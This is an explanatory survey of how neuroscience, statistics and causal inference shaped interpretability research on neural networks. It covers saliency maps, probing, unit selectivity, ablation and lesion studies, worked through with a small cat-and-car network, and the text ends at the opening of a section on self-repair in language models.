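# How neuroscience, compressed sensing, causal inference and statistics shaped interpretability research

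## What interpretability research studies and how it first judged explanations

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind current image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, so nobody writes down how the finished network does its task. The field takes much of its method from four older disciplines: neuroscience, compressed sensing (a branch of signal processing that recovers signals from few measurements), causal inference and statistics. Before drawing on them, researchers judged an explanation simply by whether it looked right to a person.

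### A network small enough to read

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total. In many networks, a unit passes on zero if the total is negative. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector.

One example is a network with two inputs and two units between input and output. The input x₁ is 1 when a photograph shows a cat and 0 otherwise, and x₂ indicates a car in the same way.

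- A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = A − 2B

| Photograph | x₁ | x₂ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| car only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Described from the outside, the network outputs 1 when exactly one of the two objects is present. An explanation from the inside adds how it does this: A counts the objects, B comes on only when both are present, and the last step uses B to cancel the count. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for such understanding. Someone who understands a network's mechanisms can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. A real classifier does the same kind of arithmetic, and researchers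 who have its weights can inspect any step, but there are far too many steps to read them all.

This example illustrates three of the field's basic terms. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Here, "both objects present" is a feature, and its direction is the B axis. Unit A's activation rises for a cat and also for a car, which makes it a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses the same pair to illustrate the term. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from activations. A probe on this layer could learn to detect whether both objects are present, but it couldn't tell a lone cat from a lone car, because those two photographs produce identical activations.

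Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activation to see what changes. Holding B at 0 changes the output for the "both" photograph from 0 to 2 and doesn't change the other three outputs. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a behaviour, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when run alone. The path through A is a circuit that gets three of the four photographs right, but it would look perfect on a test set with no photograph of both objects.

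Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Under this stricter definition, a direction found with a probe is only a candidate feature until researchers test it by intervening on it.

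### Saliency maps and pictures

Researchers could once inspect a whole neural network by hand. When David Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, in 1986, they examined each weight and activation of their small networks and compared what they found with how a person would do the task. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this was arguably the first study of the kind now called mechanistic interpretability. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, and its successors were too large to inspect this way, but visualization methods could scale to them.

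Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the saliency map, an image that marks the pixels with most influence on a classifier's verdict. They started from a case where influence is obvious. If a class score S is a plain weighted sum of pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

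S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes with one pixel value. The map shows the absolute value of each entry or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

On the small network, with both objects present, a slight increase in either input raises both A and B by that amount, so the output changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. The saliency map is therefore 1 for the cat and 1 for the car. These values are correct, but they don't show the counting or the cancelling. Barez and colleagues likewise criticize real saliency maps for marking influential regions without showing how the model represents those pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

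Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for randomly selected test images, which was better practice than hand-picking them. They also ran one numerical test, using the maps to locate objects in a public contest. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but the winning system had trained on object locations and theirs had not. That is a respectable score for a by-product, but the contest measured whether the maps found the object, not whether the classifier relied on it.

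Other researchers looked at units inside the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took groups of units that apply one filter across the image, found the nine strongest activations for each group, and projected these back into pixels. From these projections, they concluded that groups responded to corners in the second layer, mesh patterns and text in the third, and dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth. The images that most strongly activated one group in the fifth layer had little in common, but they inferred from the projections that it responded to the grass in the background.

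Some of the evidence came from experiments rather than visual inspection. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and found that the probability of "Pomeranian" fell when the square covered the dog's face. Their visualizations also revealed faults in the design of AlexNet's first two layers, and fixing these faults improved classification, which lends some support to the explanations.

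Within weeks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) cast doubt on these example lists. The researchers collected the images that most activate a unit, as was standard, then did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. The images for a random mixture also seemed to belong together, both on handwritten digits and on AlexNet. So a coherent list of top images cannot show that a unit is more meaningful than a random mixture. Szegedy and colleagues also judged coherence by eye, which limits their result.

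### Plausibility as the test

Researchers judged explanations largely by whether they looked right, partly because people wanted explanations they could understand. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and by that definition a human reader is a sensible judge. They observed that evaluation mostly relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they granted that this was a reasonable first test. Another reason for relying on appearance was that nobody knew the true mechanism of a large classifier, so nobody could check an explanation against it.

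In practice the human reader was usually the inventor of the method, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) lists as a major limitation of visualisation. Researchers who appealed to human understanding seldom measured it. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five included a study with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a far lower figure of 0.7 per cent, but this is a share of a much larger literature, and the paper found human studies through a keyword search that probably missed some.

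A more serious weakness is that a convincing explanation can be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help users does not solve this problem. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the more sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

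Sharkey and colleagues cite a case that shows how judging explanations by eye can favor the wrong one. Some image models identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A faithful saliency map for such a model would highlight the fingers and look broken, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the fish would look excellent. When a map highlights the fingers, a reader can't tell by looking whether the map is wrong or the model relies on the wrong feature.

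Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that vivid pictures give a feeling of comprehension whether or not they depict anything real, that researchers can pick flattering examples without meaning to, and that many studies had no baseline to show what a meaningless result would look like. Saliency maps were especially prone to these problems, because gradients tend to emphasise edges and people find edges meaningful anyway. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already found that some methods produce maps that do not depend on the model. Leavitt and Morcos also cited two experiments on whether maps help people predict a network's output, one of which found no improvement and the other a weak one. They still wanted researchers to use intuition, but as a source of hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

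Despite this criticism, Barez and colleagues still find methods that rest on intuitive plausibility, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, still call for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Faithfulness also remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it "an open validation problem" because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

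Each of the four disciplines offered an alternative to judging explanations by eye. Judging what a discipline contributed requires knowing its tools, its standard of evidence (the result that would make a practitioner accept or drop an explanation) and what it cannot detect even when applied perfectly. The small network shows why the last of these matters. A probe that reads "both present" from B passes its test if it is accurate on new photographs, but it would be just as accurate if the output ignored B. Ablating B can show that the output depends on it, but not what B represents.

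### Identifiability

The statistical idea of identifiability bears on all four disciplines. A quantity is identifiable when the evidence, under stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value. If two friends report that they spent 10 euros between them, they may have spent 3 and 7, or 5 and 5, and measuring the total more carefully would not show which. If they add that their two amounts multiply to 21, the amounts must be 3 and 7. Who spent which is still unknown, so the evidence identifies the pair up to a swap. This remaining ambiguity is called a symmetry, and it matters only if we need to know who spent which amount.

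Networks raise the same problem. Suppose we replace the two units of the small network with C = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and D = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and make the output C + D. The output stays the same for all four inputs, but neither unit counts objects any more. C now detects a cat without a car, and D detects a car without a cat. Inputs and outputs alone therefore cannot identify the mechanism, but examining the units distinguishes these two networks.

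A test may not tell every pair of explanations apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was true, then enumerated the candidate explanations. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways. They also tried two candidate algorithms. Both passed a strict test of whether interventions on the algorithm matched interventions on the network, and each did so at several places in the network. The exhaustive search was possible because the network was so small, and the result does not establish how many explanations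 would pass in a large one. It does show that passing a test, even a causal one, does not prove that rival explanations would fail it. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a defect, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

### When the borrowed methods arrived

The histories by Mueller and colleagues and by Barez and colleagues, together with the papers above, give this rough chronology.

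| Discipline | Older work | Arrival in research on networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Recordings from single nerve fibres and cells, 1926 to 1959 | Pictures of single units from 2009; probes, 2015 to 2019; systematic counts of what units respond to, 2017 |
| Compressed sensing and sparse coding | Sparse coding of images, 1996 | Toy models of crowded layers, 2022; feature extraction from large language models, 2023 to 2024 |
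| Causal inference | Counterfactual theory of causation, 1973; mediation analysis, 1992 to 2001 | First interventions on activations, 2017 to 2018; mediation analysis, 2020; matching networks to algorithms, 2021 |
| Statistics | Identifiability, 1971 | Randomisation checks, 2018; identifiability of explanations, 2025 |

The 2017 counts come from *Network Dissection*, which matched single units to visual concepts. Isolated uses of ablation and random controls came earlier than the table suggests. In 2013, when the first saliency maps for large classifiers appeared, Zeiler and Fergus were already ablating layers, and Szegedy and colleagues were using random directions as a control.

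## Neuroscience: selective neurons, population codes and decoding

The first experiment that neural network researchers took from neuroscience was to record a single neuron, vary the stimulus, and name the neuron after whatever excites it most. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that fired strongly for a bar of light at one angle and weakly or not at all at other angles. By 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues had reported cells in the monkey's temporal lobe with much more elaborate preferences, forerunners of what neuroscientists now call face cells. In the same year Horace Barlow turned the method into a theory, proposing that a high-level neuron stands for something about as specific as a word, and that a few active neurons are enough for a perception.

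By this standard, a neuron detects faces if it responds more to faces than to anything else the experimenter tried. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that research on image classifiers moved from selective units to populations, as brain research had, and met the same problems of inference.

### Selective units in networks

An experimenter with a network can look for a unit's preferred stimulus in a collection of images, as Zeiler and Fergus did, or construct one. Constructing one is called feature visualisation. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image x in the direction that most increases the unit's activation a(x):

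x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small step size. Saliency maps use the same kind of gradient, but feature visualisation applies it repeatedly to produce a new image.

The image can mislead even when the search works perfectly. In the cat-and-car network, suppose the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and the search starts with a faint trace of both objects. Unit A's activation rises equally with each input, so the search ends at a cat together with a car. Someone who saw only that picture would call A a detector of the pair, but A also responds to a cat alone. The unit that detects the pair is B. Leavitt and Morcos repeat a subtler example from Ferenc Huszár. A unit that responds to random static may have a plain grey square as its optimal input, which looks nothing like the static that activates it in practice. Grey is the average of all static images, but in a space of thousands of dimensions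 almost every sample lies far from the average.

The Circuits project, which Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing in 2020, combined several tests on units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves at particular orientations. They drew artificial curves, rotated them and plotted each unit's response against the angle, which gives what physiologists call a tuning curve. They also examined the weights on the connections into these units, which Hubel and Wiesel could not do for the neurons they recorded in cats. Curves suit tests with artificial stimuli because an experimenter can draw them at every angle, but for most units nobody knows what the relevant range of stimuli would be.

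*Network Dissection* replaced the experimenter's eye with a score, in a procedure that its authors compare to a 2005 study of single neurons in the human brain. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels with about 1,200 concepts. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of image positions, and marked the regions above it. Then they compared those regions with the labelled ones across the whole collection:

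IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150 and the two overlap in 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The researchers called a unit a detector when its score passed 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because a unit with an overlap of only 10 pixels would score 10/240, or just under 0.042, and count as a lamp detector even though 90 per cent of what it marks is not lamp. Their comparisons between networks still held at other thresholds. Human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels that people had written.

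The score also allowed a better test of the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures of units look as meaningful as the units themselves. *Network Dissection* randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it. So single units in AlexNet line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do, but a network can classify just as well without that alignment.

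### Mixed selectivity and population codes

By then many neuroscientists had moved away from Barlow's view. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found they could work out the direction of a monkey's reach from the combined activity of many motor cells, although each cell responded to a wide range of directions. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues identified the kind of object a person was viewing from the overall pattern of activity in a brain scan, even after they left out the areas that responded most strongly to that kind of object.

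In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues strengthened the case against labelling single cells, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Many cells there show mixed selectivity, meaning their response depends on a combination of several aspects of the task, so no single label fits. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the finding, the population still carried information about the task variables after the analysis excluded the individually selective neurons.

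Ba (2025) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that dopamine neurons encode both the value and the salience of a stimulus. Suppose one neuron's response, measured from its resting rate, is value + salience, and another's is value − salience. Neither response alone reveals the value, but their sum is twice the value and their difference is twice the salience. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time would find that each mixes the two variables, and might miss that both can be recovered from the pair.

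Mixed responses can also be useful in themselves. The cat-and-car network must output 1 when exactly one object is present, and no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can do that. If a cat adds 1 and a car adds 1, the two together add 2. Unit B responds only when both are present, so the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2B gives the correct output.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat mixed selectivity in brains and polysemantic neurons in networks as a shared problem. Network researchers responded to it much as neuroscientists had. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes their response as a switch from neurons to directions in activation space. They switched partly because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

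### Deleting selective units

If selective units do the work in a network, deleting them should hurt more than deleting unselective ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it prefers and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

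Morcos and colleagues took three networks, trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and the large ImageNet collection. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn (in the photograph networks, each group of units that share a filter) and recorded how much the network's error rose. They then compared this rise with the unit's selectivity for classes, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. On digits the correlation was 0.095, close to no relation. On small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units mattered less, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers and the later ones showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through highly selective units may be misleading. They left open whether selectivity for simpler features,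 such as edges or textures, would behave the same way.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They deleted a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest of 365 drops will be large partly by chance, but chance does not explain why deleting a bed unit reduced accuracy on bedrooms. Both results can be right, since selectivity predicted damage to particular classes but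 not overall damage. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

Deletion has another weakness. A network may hold copies of the same information in several units, and then removing any one of them does little. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided deletion altogether by changing how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. They trained networks to minimise

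loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

so that a negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. In one network they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 at a cost of 2 points. In another, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by over 2 points. Encouraging it lowered accuracy everywhere. They also checked that the networks had not merely moved the selectivity onto mixtures of units. This is good evidence that a classifier can manage without class-selective units. It says less about a network trained in the usual way, which has such units and may well rely on them, as the bed unit suggests.

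Language models have given equally mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for language-selective units the way neuroscientists find language areas in a brain scan, by comparing responses to real sentences and to strings of non-words. When they set the most selective 1 per cent of units to zero, models that had completed "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish, while deleting random units left the phrase nearly intact. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the method may pick out a few units with extreme activations, whose removal damages everything a model does. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to mathematics and to reasoning about other people's beliefs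 in 16 models. Deleting the most responsive units did no significant extra damage on any of the six benchmarks, and on one set of mathematics problems, deleting the least responsive units did the most damage.

### Decoding, which became probing

Once researchers stopped expecting one neuron per concept, they needed tools that read many neurons at once. Decoding is the simplest of these.

1. Present many stimuli with known labels and record the activation vector h for each.
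2. On part of the data, fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label.
3. Score the predictions on the remaining stimuli and compare the score with chance.

When applied to neural networks, the same procedure is called probing. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used it to predict a city's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on a prompt naming the city. This worked in all 17 models they tried, which ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. No single unit has to track latitude, because the probe can combine weak signals from thousands of units. But a probe this flexible may also learn the task by itself, so researchers check for this using control tasks with arbitrary labels.

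The held-out data in step 3 also matter for single neurons. Wu and colleagues searched for the neurons most selective for a concept and measured the gap between those neurons' responses to the concept and to other text. In one representative model, the gap was about 6 standard deviations on the data used for the search and about 2 on new data. On the new data, several concepts scored below a baseline of made-up concepts.

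### Representational similarity analysis

Decoding needs labels, and it cannot directly compare two systems whose units do not correspond. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a way round both problems in 2008. Representational similarity analysis compares distances between stimuli and ignores which unit does what. For each system, the researcher takes the response vectors r_i and r_j to every pair of stimuli and computes a dissimilarity, for example the ordinary Euclidean distance:

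D(i, j) = √ Σₖ (r_ik − r_jk)²

where k runs over the units or recording sites. The researcher then ranks the pairs by distance in each system and correlates the two rankings. With m pairs and no ties, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

For example, a brain region with three recording sites might respond to a cat, a dog and a car with (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 6). Network P, which has two units, might respond with (1, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 4), and Network Q with (0, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 3).

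| Pair | Brain distance (rank) | Network P (rank) | Network Q (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2.0 (1) | 1.0 (1) | 5.0 (3) |
| dog and car | 6.7 (2) | 4.5 (2) | 1.0 (1) |
| cat and car | 7.0 (3) | 5.0 (3) | 4.2 (2) |

P orders the pairs exactly as the brain region does, so ρ = 1. For Q, the rank differences are 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. With three pairs, a perfect match would arise by chance one time in six, so real studies use many more stimuli.

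Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, showed networks the images that neuroscientists use to find the brain areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. Units that met a strict criterion for selectivity appeared for each category in trained networks, but in none of the 20 untrained ones. The units selective for faces would count as face units by the standard of 1972. The researchers then compared the distances between 515 photographs, more than 132,000 pairs, in people's brain scans and in the networks. After correction for noise in the scans, people agreed with one another almost perfectly, but even the best of 35 trained networks scored 0.43 lower than people did for faces, 0.62 lower for bodies and 0.75 lower for scenes. For instance, the face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces.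 The brain's scene area also responded much less when people were in the picture, and this effect was weaker in the networks.

Dipani and Murty also removed the selective units and found that the rest predicted the brain scans about as well. Hu and colleagues cite this as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task, but the study did not measure the networks' task performance.

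Rotating a layer's axes can change the single-unit score without changing the results of the two population tools. *Network Dissection* found that such a rotation destroyed most of the detectors. But the rotation leaves every Euclidean distance between activation vectors unchanged, so representational similarity analysis would return a perfect match, and a linear probe would perform just as well if its weights were rotated to match.

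### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful decoder proves that an experimenter can extract information from a brain or network, but not that the brain or network uses it. Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues showed this difference in human vision in 2018. They decoded the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, then tested where that activity also predicted behaviour. They reasoned that people should be quicker to categorise images that lie further from the decoder's dividing line. Hu and colleagues report that activity predicted behaviour in only a subset of the decodable areas.

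Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found a similar gap in language models in 2021. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense could not help with the answer, but probes could still recover that property. A model may keep information from earlier training or pick it up while learning something else.

In the same year Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which adds an intervention. They train a linear probe for a property, then delete the direction w that it relies on from every activation vector:

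h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

After deleting the first probe's direction from the model's activations, researchers train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe does better than chance. The model then continues from the edited activations. If its predictions worsen more than they do after deleting the same number of random directions, the model was using something in the deleted space. The accuracy of the original probes was a poor predictor of how much the predictions worsened.

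The cat-and-car network shows why the deletion has to be repeated, and how repeating it can cause errors unrelated to the deleted property. Suppose a probe detects "both present" from B. After B is deleted, a new probe can still detect it from A, which is 2 for the photograph with both objects and at most 1 for the others. Deleting A as well removes the property, but the output is then 0 for every photograph, so the network fails on a lone cat and a lone car. These errors occur because A also carried other information along the same direction, and the method removed all of it.

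Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations to see whether it induces a concept. Wu and colleagues took the average activation on sentences about Paris, subtracted a neutral baseline and added the difference to a model's activations, which shifted a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. Forcing a high value on the single neuron most selective for a concept only degraded the text. Adding the direction therefore steers the text better than forcing the neuron, though the model may not use that direction when no one intervenes.

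### What selectivity and decoding cannot detect

All these methods depend on a list of stimuli and labels drawn up in advance. In *Network Dissection*, a unit that tracks a concept missing from the labelled images scores low. The choice of criterion can matter as much as the list. When Wu and colleagues looked for number neurons by linear correlation, they found only units whose response rises or falls steadily with the number. In the same models, a criterion that allowed for curved responses picked out hundreds or thousands of units whose response peaks at a middle value, as number neurons in brains do. Dipani and Murty found that two standard sets of test images picked out very different "selective" units in the same network.

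A probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is absent. The two inputs of the cat-and-car network determine whether exactly one object is present, but no linear probe on those inputs can detect this. A more powerful probe could, but it would be doing the network's computation itself.

Even when researchers know that a property is both decodable and used, they still don't know what operation the network performs on it. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies find a neuron with a causal effect but don't specify what the neuron does.

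## Neuroscience: lesions and levels of analysis

The oldest way to find out what a part of the brain does is to see which abilities a person loses when it is damaged. In 1861 Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe, and neurologists have used the same reasoning since. Unlike decoding, a lesion tests whether an ability depends on the damaged part. But an ability can depend on a part that doesn't perform it, just as cutting a car's fuel line stops the car even though the fuel line doesn't turn the wheels.

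### Three ways to ablate a unit

Ablation is the network version of a lesion. A surgeon can simply remove tissue, but the next layer of a network needs a number from every unit, so the experimenter has to choose one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the unit's output to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs.
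- Resample ablation copies the unit's output from a run on some other input.

This choice can reverse the result. In the cat-and-car network, unit A outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four photographs, so its average is 1. For a lone cat, the intact network outputs A − 2B = 1.

| Ablation of A, lone cat | Value of A | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| zero | 0 | 0 |
| mean | 1 | 1 |
| resample | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |

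Zero ablation suggests that the network needs A to recognise the cat, but mean ablation suggests that it doesn't, only because the average happens to equal the correct value. On the empty photograph, mean ablation wrongly raises the output to 1.

All three methods can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. When both objects are present, B is 1, and setting A to 0 gives an output of −2, which never occurs in the intact network. Resampling A from the empty photograph has the same effect, because it sets A to 0, which is a normal value for A but never occurs when B is 1. Rushing and Nanda warn that models may behave erratically in such states, so an error after ablation may come from the unusual combination of values and not from the loss of the unit's function.

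### Lesions in a microprocessor

Lesion reasoning is hard to check in a brain because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tested it and several other neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

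| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,565 | 45% |
| one | 186 | 5% |
| two | 200 | 6% |
| all three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as adders, so none is specific to Donkey Kong. A researcher reasoning from lesions would still call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" if removing it stopped only that game.

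A small example shows how a general part can look specialised. An adder works in binary, column by column, and carries a 1 when a column overflows:

3 + 1 = 011 + 001 = 100 = 4

Suppose a damaged transistor holds the carry out of the second column from the right at 0. The chip then computes 3 + 1 as 000, but it gets 2 + 1 right because that sum doesn't need the carry. A game that never needs a total above 3 before its first frame will start normally, while a game that needs a larger total may crash. An experimenter who tried only these two games would conclude that the transistor is specific to the second, although it computes a carry for any program. Testing a different set of games would change the list of "specialised" transistors.

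Methods like those in the previous section also revealed little about how the chip works. Some transistors had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed directly helped set it. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, some patterns matched the chip's clock and read-write signal, but this explained little about how the chip processes information. Another analysis inferred influence by testing whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another, and it found some true connections but missed others.

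Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from processors to brains, but a neural network is closer to the chip than a brain is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers know a network's causal structure completely, can read all its activations and can intervene as often as they like. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to the simulated chip, so access alone does not make lesions informative. They thought they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Network researchers can come closer to this with inputs that differ in only one respect, such as two prompts that differ by a word.

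Researchers still lack an engineer's knowledge of which parts belong together. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests working up through a chip by varying the voltages first on one transistor, then on a logic gate, then on an adder. In a brain, it is hard to know what the modules are beyond the single neuron. McGrath and colleagues likewise say that the correct unit of analysis in neural networks is unclear.

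### Recovery in songbirds

Unlike the simulated chip, a brain adjusts to damage. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, disabled a brain area called Nif in zebra finches in two ways and got very different results. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, an area thought to generate the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif with a drug, five birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had degenerated into something like a young bird's babble. When they destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much as before.

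The drug experiment alone would suggest that the song depends on Nif, but the lesion experiment suggests otherwise. To find out why the results differed, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with successful lesions, HVC's background activity fell sharply, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song was reliably back to normal. Relearning cannot explain the recovery in the birds with lesions on both sides, because they had not sung in the meantime. In a simulation, HVC cells that lost Nif's input no longer reached their firing thresholds, and the sequence recovered when the cells adjusted those thresholds. On this account, the song's timing is generated outside Nif, but HVC normally relies on a level of excitation from Nif, so silencing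 Nif disrupted the song by disrupting HVC.

Behaviour can return to normal before the neural activity behind it fully does. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes a later songbird experiment in which muting many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupted song for 30 to 90 days. The birds then recovered a song very like the original, but some of their neural activity remained abnormal.

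A lesion can also have little lasting effect because another area does the same job. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Destroying either one alone causes only temporary deficits, but destroying both causes lasting ones. This is overdetermination, in which several components are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

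### Self-repair in language models

When part of a language model is ablated, later layers often make up for some of the damage within the same forward pass, which researchers call self-repair. The model's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so it cannot adapt over hours as a finch does.

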